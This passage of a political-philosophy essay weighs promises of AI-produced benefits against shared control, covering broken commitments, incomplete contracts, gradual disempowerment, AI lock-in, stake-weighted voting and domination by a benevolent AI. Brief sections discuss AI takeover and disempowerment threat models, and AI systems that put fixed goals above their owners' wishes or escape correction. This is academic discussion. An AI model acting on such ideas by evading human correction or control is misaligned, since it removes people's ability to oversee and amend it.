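| Priority view, A only, f(w) = ln w | 0.78 |
| Priority view, A only, f(w) = −1/w | 0.93 |
| Priority view, A and B, f(w) = ln w | 0.895 |
| Sufficiency view, 80 is enough, with the logarithm below 80 | 0.86 |
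| Sufficiency view, 50 is enough | No value below 1 |

The stronger the priority for the worst-off, the more reliable the promise has to be, because a broken promise leaves A at the very bottom. If 50 is enough, equal control takes her past the threshold for certain, and no gamble can improve on that. The first row also shows that at a probability of 0.7, the promise gives A more well-being on average, so she might want to take it. The priority view still ranks it lower, because f measures how much a gain matters morally, not how A feels about risk.

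Small risks add up over time. Suppose the 90 units are due in the future, and the controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning the promise. After 25 years, the chance that the promise still stands is about 0.78, the break-even point for A alone. On the combined score for A and B, the promise stops being worth it after about 11 years.

Control can also fail. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson, who discuss this case, defend their assumption that the vote is permanent by arguing that people become harder to exclude once they have formed parties. Suppose instead that A keeps her half of the control with probability s, and stays at 10 if she loses it. The promise is then better whenever p exceeds 0.78 times s. If a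 government willing to break its promises would be just as willing to abolish votes, p equals s and A should take the promise.

Defenders of this view therefore have to show that control is clearly more secure than promises, not just that promises are insecure. There is some reason to think it is, because A can use her vote to oppose people who want to abolish it, while a payment that has stopped gives her no means of getting it restored. The size of the difference will vary from place to place.

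### Cases the instructions do not cover

A person in need can lose out even if nobody breaks a promise to her, because no promise covers everything. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter a great deal. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not specify ash content. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant would have to pay heavily to bring coal from anywhere else.

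Hart asks who has the right to decide about things the contract leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart distinguished *specific rights*, which a contract lists, from *residual rights*, which cover everything else, and argued that owning something means holding the residual rights over it. If the power plant had bought the mine in advance, it could have ordered the mine to supply the cleaner coal.

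An AI system's instructions have the same kind of gaps. Suppose they require the system to provide A with food, housing and medical care, and then a drug that slows ageing appears. Someone has to decide whether the drug counts as medical care. If B holds the residual rights, he can call it a luxury and deny it to A without breaking the terms of his promise. Such cases will become more common as AI changes the world.

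Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A judge will add terms that any reasonable person would have agreed to. Developers could try to train AI systems to fill gaps in the same way. This would help A if it worked, but the residual rights would remain, because someone would still choose whose laws and customs the system learned from and decide when it had misread them.

Dependence makes the gaps more dangerous. If A sells her farm because the system feeds her, she will be in a much weaker position when the next gap appears. In Hart's example, a power plant's owner who foresees the trouble may build the plant at an equal distance from several mines, even though transport then costs more. A might likewise keep her farm as insurance, even though she no longer needs it.

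A should not necessarily hold all the residual rights. Hart points out that a mine manager who needs the owner's permission to try out a new idea has less reason to think of one. If A could veto every change to the system, its developers might stop improving it, which would hurt her too. One solution is to let control depend on how things are going. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists, in which the investors often gained voting or board control if the company's earnings fell below a set level. Similarly, A could have a veto that took effect only if her income or health fell below an agreed floor. She would need someone she trusted to measure whether it had, and the veto would have to work when she used it.

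### When the powerful no longer need people's work

Most people today can rely on more than promises. Employers pay them because their work is useful, and governments educate them partly because educated workers pay more tax. AI that replaced human labour would remove these reasons. This effect is called the *intelligence curse*, by analogy with the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to stay poorer and less free than expected. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools or listen to its citizens, and one funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

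*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. They do so explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott, and implicitly because economies and states depend on human work and thought, and so must keep people fed. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, much less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Companies that profited from the change could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

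For this to happen, firms and governments that rely on AI only need to outcompete those that hold back; no AI system has to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild result, in which people live comfortably but lose their influence over what the economy is for, and a severe one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. Only the severe result would leave A's needs unmet.

AI could also make revolts cheaper to put down. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson say that elites may have to create democracy when repression costs too much and nobody believes their offers of concessions. If cameras and drones made repression cheap, an elite could refuse both concessions and the vote, as it could in the model if there were never a year when revolt threatened it.

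*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax, and would want to if the argument about incentives is right. Passing the tax early therefore helps only if people keep enough power to punish a repeal.

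There are reasons to doubt that people are neglected once their labour is no longer needed. Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Norway shared its oil wealth through a democracy it had already built, and Oman's public services grew quickly under an autocrat, so Irwin and colleagues have weak grounds for listing Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Many governments also pay pensions to retired people, most of whom no longer work. Their votes probably help, which suggests that votes can partly replace labour as a source of influence. But younger voters also have reasons to support pensions, since they care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves.

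Sympathy can also give people without influence some protection. The members of Parliament whom Mill described were generous to workers who could not vote them out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership of capital, redistribution or a basic income might keep people well off. But they argue that those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who do not, so generosity would have to survive constant competition. That seems plausible for private firms, but less clear for a government with no serious rivals, which could stay generous for a long time if it wanted to.

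The argument also applies less directly to the people who are worst off now. Someone too ill to work already has no labour to withhold, and gets help because others care about her or because the law requires it. She never had much bargaining power to lose, so AI would threaten her mainly by weakening the workers and taxpayers who have supported that law.

### Whether an AI system could keep the promise itself

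So far, the danger has come from people who can change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make extremely stable institutions possible. AI systems could preserve an exact record of an institution's purpose, pursue that purpose and prevent disruption. Past institutions often changed because their leaders died, foreign powers intervened or new values spread, but an institution run by AI might be able to resist all of these.

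If so, B could build a system that gives A 90 units every year, then give up his power to change it. The probability p would be close to 1. A would then do better with the promise than with half the control on every line of the table except the last, where equal control already guarantees her enough. This is probably the most important reply to the instrumental argument, because it uses AI to solve the commitment problem.

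For this to work, B must have given up the power to retrain the system. A system that follows its owner's wishes doesn't help A, because A is worried about B's wishes. *Law-Following AI 3* makes a related point about agreements between states. Two countries might promise not to race to build AGI and to share the profits later. But if their AI systems would break the law whenever it served the people in charge, promises made before AGI about what happens afterwards become harder to believe. To protect A, a system has to put the promise above its owner's wishes, and A has to be able to check that it does.

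The more firmly B commits himself, the harder it becomes to correct mistakes. The system's designers may have misunderstood what A needs, or her needs may change, and if nobody can alter the system, such errors are permanent. The earlier calculation also applies here, with a useless goal in place of a broken promise. If f is the logarithm and we consider only A, even an unbreakable promise is worse than a secure half if the chance that the fixed goal gives her nothing of value is more than about 22 per cent.

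B could instead allow changes to the system only with the agreement of A or of an independent body that she trusts. The system would then be hard to abuse and possible to repair. But A would hold a veto over changes to the terms that concern her, which is a narrow share of control.

A binding device is also useless to A until someone has made her a promise worth binding. If she has no influence when B writes the goal, B can lock in one that gives her well-being no weight, and she will stay at 10 for as long as the system lasts.

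### Who has to hold the influence, and how much

The instrumental argument requires someone with both a reason to protect A and the power to do it, but this need not be A herself. A trade union might bargain for her, or a court might order the controller to pay. Competition could also help, just as having several mines nearby would protect the power plant. If A could switch to another AI system, the controller of the first would have some reason to treat her well, at least if she had money to spend.

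Each of these protectors can also fail her. A union may betray its poorest members' interests, and a government may appoint judges who side with the controller. A can respond if she can vote out the union's leaders or the government, so she probably needs some influence of her own. That influence could be quite indirect, and it need not include any say over how an AI system is run day to day.

The argument also doesn't clearly give people in need more control than others. Mill wanted a voice for every citizen, because anyone without one is exposed, "no matter who". If A's friends ran the system, B would have reason to want a vote too. The break-even calculation also compares a promise with an *equal* share. The risk of broken promises doesn't show that A should control the nine tenths of the output that she would need to reach 100 on her own. She has less to fall back on than B, who would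 still be at 90 if he received nothing. That is a reason to protect her first, for instance with a guaranteed minimum that a court can enforce, but not obviously a reason to give her extra votes.

Equal votes may do little to protect the worst-off when they are a minority. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote makes promises of redistribution credible because the poor outnumber the rich and can set the tax themselves. They note that extending the vote has "no commitment value" if the poor are still not a majority. The poorest tenth of a population would need allies or a veto before its votes made any promise more credible.

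Even a majority can have the vote but little leverage. After 1870, every man over 25 in the German Empire could vote, but landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside, and the parliament could not appoint ministers. Hart describes a similar problem in business. Buying the coal mine does the power plant little good if only the present manager knows how to run it, because she can still demand high pay. If only one company could operate a powerful AI system, the public could vote to give A her 90 units and the company could ignore the result. Besides a majority, voters would need someone else who could take over the system.

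## The view that voting power should rise with what a person has at stake

Equal votes give the poorest tenth of a population little protection when the other nine tenths want something else. One remedy is to give more weight to the votes of people whom a decision affects more. In 2010 Brighouse and Fleurbaey stated this idea as a general principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Their trustees for children are one application of it. They measure stakes by human flourishing, not just by money, and they don't think strong feelings about an issue are enough to entitle anyone to more power.

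The principle fits many familiar practices. It requires equal votes when everyone has about the same at stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think citizens do in a general election. When only one person has anything at stake, it gives her the whole decision, which is how they explain rights over one's own body and beliefs. It also explains why towns settle local questions. If democracy meant equal power for all, they argue, everyone on Earth should vote on every important question. Existing elections already weight votes unequally, because they give equal votes to a limited group and none to outsiders.

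Applied to AI, the principle would ignore borders. A farmer in Malawi whose harvest depended on a system built in California would have some power over it, while a Californian it never affected would have none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want some kind of world government because so many issues now have worldwide effects. They also apply the principle inside private companies, and they doubt that, when leaving is difficult, the freedom to leave makes up for having no say.

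### Respect, autonomy and consequences

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think voting power should rise with what a person has at stake. Many theorists of democracy argue that equal respect requires equal votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this argument depends on an unstated assumption that stakes are equal. When stakes clearly differ, they find equal votes disrespectful because people with little to lose can overrule someone with a great deal to lose. They reject Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, but they point out that one bad scheme of unequal votes does not discredit all the others.

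Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also appeal to autonomy. A person has more control over her life if she alone decides what concerns only her, and they extend this to shared decisions by giving more power to those with more at stake. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail by two to one. If each person has more than half the votes on the proposal that matters most to her, all three pass.

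Neither argument has much to do with poverty. A rich man who might lose his sight has as much claim to respect and autonomy as a poor man in the same position. Only the argument from consequences links voting power to a special concern for the worst-off, and that argument depends on a theorem.

### The theorem

Suppose a group must choose between two options, x and y. Write Iᵢ(x) for how well person i's interests fare under x, and let f be the increasing, concave function that the priority view uses. The priority view prefers x if

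f(I₁(x)) + … + f(Iₙ(x)) > f(I₁(y)) + … + f(Iₙ(y)).

Now hold a vote in which person i's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always chooses the option the priority view ranks higher.

The proof compares the total weight behind each option. People vote for the option under which they do better, so the weight behind x equals what its supporters would gain if x won, measured through f, and the weight behind y equals what its supporters would lose, measured the same way. Therefore x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which is exactly when the sum of f over everyone is higher under x than under y. Anyone who does equally well under both options has no weight and adds the same amount to both sums, so she doesn't affect the result.

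The method also avoids a defect of simple majority voting. With three options, one majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a, so no option beats both of the others. This cannot happen with the theorem's weights, because each option has a single score and the option with the higher score always wins.

Suppose a town has to decide how to use an AI system. Option x would treat a poor woman's illness, and option y would make life more comfortable for her two richer neighbours. Let f be the square root.

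| | Well-being under x | Well-being under y | Plain difference | Voting weight | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor woman | 16 | 1 | 15 | 4 − 1 = 3 | x |
| Richer neighbour | 64 | 81 | 17 | 9 − 8 = 1 | y |
| Richer neighbour | 64 | 81 | 17 | 9 − 8 = 1 | y |

A simple majority chooses y by two to one. A utilitarian also prefers y, since total well-being is 163 under y and 144 under x. Under weighted voting, x wins by 3 to 2. It is also better on the priority view, because the square roots of people's well-being levels add up to 20 under x and 19 under y.

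The poor woman wins because the square root gives more weight to changes near the bottom. She has less at stake in plain well-being than either neighbour, since she stands to lose 15 units from y and each of them stands to gain 17. If the weights were the plain differences, y would win by 34 to 15.

The proof doesn't require f to be concave, either. If f(w) = w, the theorem shows that a weighted vote ranks options as a utilitarian would. Whoever chooses f therefore decides how much priority the worst-off get, and the vote only applies that choice.

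The weighted vote does not give the poor woman a veto. A third neighbour with the same interests as the other two would tie the vote, and a fourth would defeat her. With the logarithm as f, it would take twelve neighbours to defeat her. Against only two, however, she holds three of the five votes, so neither neighbour can change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a voter's power can differ from her voting weight in this way in small groups, but think the difference matters little in large electorates.

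### When need brings no vote

Suppose a fourth person in the town has 1 unit under both options. Nobody there is worse off than she is, yet her voting weight is zero, while the comfortable neighbours each have a weight of 1. Under this principle, need affects a person's voting power only when the decision would change how well her life goes.

Neither x nor y would help or harm her, but she might have a great deal at stake in which options reach the ballot. If a third option would lift her from 1 to 16, she would have a weight of 3 in any vote between that option and x or y. If nobody proposes it, she never gets to use that weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey claim only that weighted voting finds the best of the options put to the voters. A company that drew up the list of possible goals for an AI system could therefore leave out the one that would help her most, and a perfectly weighted vote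 would not reveal the omission. One could extend the principle to decisions about the list, but somebody would have to draw up the options for those decisions too.

The sufficiency view distributes votes differently. Suppose that 50 units are enough and that gains above 50 count for nothing. Both neighbours are above 50 whichever option wins, so they lose their votes and the poor woman decides alone, as she would even if a million people like them preferred y. Votes depend on security rather than wealth, so a rich man who would fall from 81 to 40 under y would still have one.

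If AI made everyone secure under every option, nobody's vote would have any weight and the vote could not settle anything. If the sufficiency view's second round then broke the tie, the matching votes would be proportional to each person's unweighted gain above the threshold. A person who was only just secure would then have no more power than a very rich person who stood to gain the same amount.

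### Weights for every pair of options

The theorem requires a new set of weights for each pair of options. Suppose the town also considers option z, under which the poor woman would have 4 units and each neighbour 100.

| Contest | Poor woman | Each neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 3 for x | 1 for y | x wins by 3 to 2 |
| x against z | 2 for x | 2 for z | z wins by 4 to 2 |
| y against z | 1 for z | 1 for z | z wins by 3 to 0 |

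The poor woman has 60 per cent of the votes in the first contest and a third in the other two. If officials kept the weights from the first contest, she would defeat z by 3 to 2. Yet the priority view ranks z highest, with a score of 22 against 20 for x. Fixed extra votes for the poor can therefore give them more power than the priority view supports. With ten options, officials would have to calculate 45 sets of weights, one for each pair. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit this may be tedious and offer the principle as a guideline, not a ready-made procedure.

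A simpler method gives each voter a single weight for the whole ballot. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, worked out how far the winner's total utility can fall below that of the best option under such methods. Without information about stakes, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can choose an option that is worse than the best by any factor. Suppose instead that each voter's weight is the gap in utility between her best and worst options, and the option with the most weighted first choices wins. The best option is then at most m times as good as the winner, where m is the number of options. No rule that reweights votes can guarantee a better result unless it picks the winner partly at random. Their model allows any non-negative numbers as utilities, so the same limit holds for square roots. In the town, this method gives x 3 votes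 and z 4, so it correctly picks z. With ten options, however, the winner is guaranteed only to be at least a tenth as good as the best.

Rough estimates of stakes still help, because the limit grows only in proportion to the error in the weights. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where officials proposed allowing taller buildings to create more affordable housing. Suppose that a tenth of residents are renters who might lose their homes and have 100 units each at stake, and that the rest are homeowners with 1 unit each. The proposal loses nine to one if votes are equal, but wins by about eleven to one if they are weighted by stakes. It would still win if officials had overestimated the renters' stakes by a factor of ten. An error that large is harmless here only because the stakes are so lopsided, and in the town a modest error would change the result.

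### Why hold a vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know enough to set the weights still can't replace the vote with a calculation, because a person's stake shows how strong their interest is but not which option it favors. The planners of a reservoir can know that it will transform the lives of everyone in a valley without knowing whether those people would rather stay or take compensation and leave. The residents therefore get heavily weighted votes, and the planners learn their preferences from how they vote.

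This works well when the evidence about how much people have at stake comes from something like a map of who lives in the valley. It works less well for the poor woman, because officials who knew that she would have 16 units under one option and 1 under the other would usually also know which option gave her 16.

AI might weaken the reply further. If a system could infer how much each option mattered to people and which was better for them, it could calculate that x scores 20 and y scores 19, and choose x without asking anyone. By the theorem, a correctly weighted vote would also have chosen x, so the argument from consequences would no longer give a reason to hold one. The arguments from respect and autonomy would still apply, but they apply to the rich as much as to the poor.

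A vote could still serve as a check on the system, but only if someone else set the weights. Suppose the system recorded the poor woman's well-being under y as 5 instead of 1. Her voting weight would drop from 3 to about 1.8, and she would lose to her neighbours even though she voted correctly. If the company that directed the system also set the weights, it could take away most of her power while leaving her the right to vote. Anyone who wants weighted votes to protect people in need therefore has to give those people, or someone they trust, some influence over the weights.

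### Mistaken and exaggerated interests

The theorem assumes that people vote for what is actually better for them. Suppose the neighbours would also do better under x, with 81 units under x and 64 under y, so that x is better for everyone. If the poor woman mistakenly votes for y, she wins by 3 to 2 and leaves all three of them worse off, whereas equal votes would have chosen x.

Angell and Huseby worry that such mistakes could compound. A disadvantaged man votes for a candidate whose policies make him poorer, his greater disadvantage gives his vote more weight, and he uses it to re-elect the candidate. This could happen with the theorem's weights, because f is steeper at lower levels of well-being, so the same change in his well-being would count for more once he was poorer. It would not happen if he noticed that the policies had hurt him and changed his vote.

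Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that good public deliberation can correct false beliefs about what a policy will do. They also think that what is good for a person depends partly on what she considers important, so outsiders should be slow to call her vote a mistake. They don't worry about people who vote for the common good, since such votes should strengthen the majority for the better option. But this holds only if those voters agree with the priority view about which option is better. If all three people in the town were utilitarians, they would choose y by 5 to 0, and the poor woman, whose vote has the most weight, would vote against her own treatment.

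People may also exaggerate their stakes. Once the weights are set, nobody gains by voting for the option she likes less, but everyone has a reason to push for a larger weight beforehand. A neighbour who persuaded officials that her weight should be 2.5 instead of 1 would change the result from x to y. Evidence about income or health would help officials check these claims, but collecting it would intrude on people's privacy.

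Another approach lets people reveal their stakes by how they spend a limited supply of votes. Social Europe's *Weighted voting, revolution and the applause in a concert hall* compares one such scheme to a casino that gives every player ten tokens, to use all at once or one at a time over ten rounds. Flanigan and colleagues analyse a related scheme, in which voters divide a fixed total of voting power between several elections. They prove that this scheme limits how bad the winners can be, but the guarantee weakens as people differ more in their total stakes.

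That is a serious weakness for people in need. Tokens show which issues matter most to a person, but not whether those issues matter more to her than to anyone else. Suppose A has ten times as much at stake as B in each of ten decisions. If the decisions are all equally important to A, and all equally important to B, each person will spend one token per decision, and they will have equal votes on all ten.

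Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking citizens to weigh everyone's stakes when they vote. Officials would then not have to measure those stakes. But in the town, x would win only if at least one of the richer neighbours voted against her own interests, so the poor woman would depend on her neighbours' sense of fairness.

### Whether unequal votes create a hierarchy

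Some philosophers object to unequal votes even if such votes produce better decisions. Niko Kolodny holds that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", and Elizabeth Anderson also insists that each citizen have the same number of votes. Both are relational egalitarians, who think that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. A person whose vote counts three times as much as her neighbour's may seem to be his superior.

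In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, Bengtson (2020) replies that people can still relate as equals when their votes have different weights because their stakes differ. He argues this separately for their moral, epistemic, social and empirical standing, and concludes that unequal votes are sometimes more just than equal ones, even by relational egalitarian standards. Angell and Huseby's example shows why this is plausible. Each of the three people outvotes the other two once, on the proposal that matters most to her, and none ranks above the others overall.

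The reply less clearly covers weights that favour the poor, because these would follow a pattern. When a rich person and a poor person stand to gain or lose the same amount, the poor person's vote would always count for more. A few extra votes would not make up for what the poor lack in money and status, so the worry can hardly be that they would rule.

A better objection is that officials would have to record who is badly off. A public record of this might stigmatize those people, just as Brighouse and Fleurbaey fear that ranking adults by competence would stigmatize those ranked low.

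Li defends equal votes by appeal to equal moral standing. Against Steven Wall's case for plural voting, Li argues that people have an important interest in being equal authors of their political community. If Li is right, the poor woman and her neighbours each have a claim to one vote. *Having enough of a say* (2025) describes a different view, Political Sufficiency, on which grave political inequality is wrong because some people have too little say. That view leaves room for unequal votes, but perhaps not for giving anyone's vote a weight of zero.

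Anyone who relies on courts to protect the worst-off should be careful about rejecting weighted votes merely because they are unequal. *Judicial Review, Plural Weighted Voting, and Democracy* (2024) argues that none of the obvious ways to distinguish judicial review from weighted voting is convincing, since both depart from political equality for the sake of better outcomes.

### Votes that follow stakes but not poverty

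Angell and Huseby accept that voting power should rise with stakes, but not that the worse-off should get extra weight. Under their *Independent Proportionality Criterion*, a person's voting weight on a decision depends only on how much that decision affects her interests, whatever her weight on other decisions. If effects were measured in well-being, with no extra weight for the worse-off, the poor woman would lose by 34 votes to 15.

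They object that the priority weights build in a theory of justice that nobody has voted on. The example supports this objection, since the square root selects x and plain differences select y. People expect to vote on questions like how much priority the poor should get. But Angell and Huseby's criterion also needs a common measure of how much a decision affects different people, and voters could disagree about that too.

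Their other objection is less successful. They take Brighouse and Fleurbaey to define a person's stake as the distance between her present position and the one justice entitles her to, so a slightly disadvantaged man whom a decision barely affects would outvote a woman whose whole future depends on it. But the theorem's weights measure the change the decision would make. With the square root, a man who would drop from 16 to 15 has a weight of about 0.13, and a woman who would drop from 81 to 16 has a weight of 5.

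The two views may also be closer in practice. Critics might fear that votes based on interests would favour the rich, who have property and investments at stake in many decisions. Angell and Huseby answer partly that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, so a poor community's interest in keeping a site important to its way of life could outweigh a billionaire's interest in a large profit. This does give extra weight to the worse-off, though it defines them by their lack of autonomy rather than by their overall well-being. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would still have more total influence than some poor people.

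### Extra votes for the poor in unequal societies

Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves hesitate to give the poor more power, and they do not recommend extra votes in the societies where need is greatest. They point out that tying votes to wealth is an old idea, since property qualifications rested partly on the belief that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They argue that in an egalitarian society nobody would be poor and votes could be roughly equal. They say it is not obvious that basing votes on wealth would be a good remedy for an unequal society, and they do not examine how such a society might become more equal.

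In *Power Inversion Democracy*, Guerrero defends giving some citizens extra votes in those societies. He would score each citizen's economic, social and epistemic power, using measures such as wealth, occupation and education. In his simplest version, officials divide citizens into a hundred equal groups by score. A vote from the most powerful group counts as 1, and a vote from the least powerful group counts as 100. In a country with 100 million voters, the least powerful million would have about as much voting strength as the most powerful 14 million.

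Guerrero argues mainly from equality. Rich and famous people already influence politics through donations, lobbying and the media, so he thinks giving everyone else heavier votes would bring total power closer to equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also regard threats, bribes and manipulation as illegitimate sources of power, but they consider it unrealistic to adjust votes for all of them. Guerrero adds that politicians would have to court the people who most need public services. He answers the objection that these people often know little about politics by saying that they may be well placed to notice whether their housing and healthcare are improving, and that politicians would have more reason to inform them. He offers no trial of the scheme to support these predictions.

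The weight of his votes depends on power, not stakes, which makes a large difference to people in need. The destitute woman with 1 unit under both x and y, who had no vote under the theorem, would probably have one of the heaviest votes in the town. A famous novelist who would die without treatment would have one of the lightest, even when the town votes on whether to provide that treatment.

Neither proposal explains why powerful people would agree to it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite grants even equal votes only under threat of revolt.

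## The view that some control is itself a human need

Suppose powerful people refuse to share control of AI but are otherwise generous. They build a system that will always feed and house everyone and treat their illnesses, then give up their own power over it, so that it takes instructions from nobody. Anyone who wanted a vote only as protection against neglect would no longer need one. Some philosophers think the people living under this system would still lack something they need, because they would have no control over what governs their lives.

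If some control is itself a human need, the difference between meeting needs and sharing control narrows. Having a say would be one of the good outcomes people have a claim to, as being fed is. Someone who cared only about outcomes would then have to count the lack of a say as a loss.

The worked example can be used to estimate how large the loss must be to matter. When an AI system follows the priority view, A and B both end at 100. Suppose that having no say lowers each person's well-being by c units, so that both end at 100 − c. Under equal control, A ends at 60 and B at 140. A is still better off under the system as long as c is below 40. If we count both people and use the logarithm, the system is better only if (100 − c)² is more than 60 × 140, so c must be below about 8.3. This limit is much lower because B also loses c units, on top of the 40 he gives up when the system favours A.

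So even a modest value for c could change the verdict. But someone has to show that c is more than zero, and that people miss having a say over the system rather than some other kind of control.

### Autonomy and citizenship on lists of needs

Doyal and Gough define needs as the preconditions for taking part, without impairment, in any form of life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Their two basic needs are physical health and autonomy. By autonomy they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Even a prisoner can have that competence, so people can need autonomy in this sense without needing control over their circumstances.

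Doyal and Gough also list intermediate needs, which researchers can measure more easily. The list includes nutritious food, clean water, protective housing, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, economic security, education and safe birth control, but not a vote. The caretaker system could provide most of the things on the list and protect the rest.

People may lose the competence to choose if they never decide anything important, but someone who runs a farm, brings up children or manages a choir gets plenty of practice without any power over an AI system.

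Braybrooke comes closer to politics by defining a basic need as something a person must have to carry out the social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list contains a life-supporting environment, whatever the body requires, companionship, education, social acceptance and recognition, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. It omits political power, even though a citizen who can influence nothing is hardly a citizen. The needs on the list equip a person to be a citizen, whether or not her society gives citizens anything to decide.

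This gap matters for the caretaker system, which might abolish the role of citizen and perhaps that of worker. One could conclude that people then need less, because they have fewer roles to fill, or that the society has wronged them by taking a role away. Only the second conclusion supports a claim to control, and it requires an argument that being a citizen is valuable in itself.

David Miller ties needs to local standards. On his account, a person is harmed when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her own society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced society but might not be one elsewhere. In a democracy, a vote could well be such a need, since a woman who is barred from voting when her neighbours can vote is less than a full member of her society. But under the caretaker system, her neighbours cannot vote on what the system does either, so she does not fall below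 any local standard.

Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, also holds that the procedures for deciding what people need should include the people in need. This supports control more than either list does, but it covers only decisions about needs, and a powerful system would decide many other things.

### The kind master

A person suffers *domination* when someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he uses it kindly. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, draws this idea from a republican tradition that goes back to defenders of ancient Rome. The seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes, but only while his master allows it.

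Pettit uses a historical example to separate outcomes from power. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, as the American colonists wanted, but in the Declaratory Act it also claimed full power to make laws binding them. The colonists were better off than before but still furious, because Parliament had asserted that it was their master.

Pettit concludes that no amount of benefit can by itself make a state legitimate. He then considers rulers who are virtuous as well as kind, so that their goodwill does not depend on a motive they happen to have, such as wanting a good name in history. He thinks their subjects are still dominated, since the rulers could become corrupt or have a weak moment. He admits that this criticism would lose its force if rulers could not lose their virtue, but he calls that idea fantastical.

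Good outcomes under a human ruler depend on the ruler's will, which can change. An AI system is a harder case because its builders might manage to fix its goals permanently, as Finnveden and colleagues argued they could. Pettit discusses a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do everything citizens might wish, and rejects it for two reasons. First, he thinks no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. A sufficiently capable AI system would prove that prediction wrong. His second reason applies however capable the robot is. Somebody has to set up its rule, and unless people can later question whether to keep it, each new generation will be subject to the will of whoever introduced it.

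That seems right about the people who set it up while they are alive and able to interfere. It is less clear once they have died or given up their power, because Pettit defines domination as a power to interfere at will, and the dead have no such power. People born a century later would have a serious complaint about living under a constitution they could not amend, but it would not be quite the same as a slave's complaint against a living master.

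*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's ideas to a benevolent superintelligent AI. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and argues that such an AI would itself dominate people as long as it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests.

Whether this applies to the caretaker system depends on how it works. If the system can reconsider how to treat people and is merely well disposed towards them, they depend on its goodwill as a slave depends on a master's. If it cannot depart from its instructions, it looks less like a master. Pettit makes a similar point about officials. A judge who would risk her position by refusing to apply the law does not dominate the man she sentences, although the state she serves may.

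On Pettit's account, people can also live under great power without being dominated if they control the terms on which it is used. He imagines that you keep spending too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday to leave that weekend and he refuses, he is following your will rather than imposing his own. No one person can set the terms for a whole state, so Pettit requires a system of influence that is equally open to everyone and that everyone is ready to accept. He considers it effective enough if people can reasonably see decisions that go against them, such as a zoning decision that lowers the value of their house, as tough luck rather than the act of a hostile will.

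Suppose an AI system closes the clinic nearest to A. If B directs the system, A has reason to resent him. If A and B share control equally, she can call the closure tough luck. But she might also call it tough luck if the system has no will and nobody directs it, because the closure would then be like a drought, which a person can hardly resent. The argument from domination is therefore strong against people who control AI and against AI systems with something like a will, but weaker against a system that has no will and that nobody can steer.

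It is also unclear whether avoiding domination is a *need*. Pettit presents it as a condition of freedom and legitimacy, and he holds that a person can be under another's power without knowing it. To count it as a need, we have to believe that unused power over someone seriously harms her even if she never finds out. People who think only experiences can make a life go better or worse will deny this.

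### What people would lose under the caretaker system

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several losses that people often conflate when they worry about AI and power. He uses *domination* to mean illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

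Bales has in mind AI systems that do not care about human flourishing, which might well bring about all of these. The caretaker system, by contrast, would not incapacitate people in the material sense, and someone who had spent her days looking for food and firewood could probably do much more with her life than before. But it would disenfranchise humanity completely, since no human would influence the course of civilisation. In the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but no longer shape the economy, which is a partial version of the same loss.

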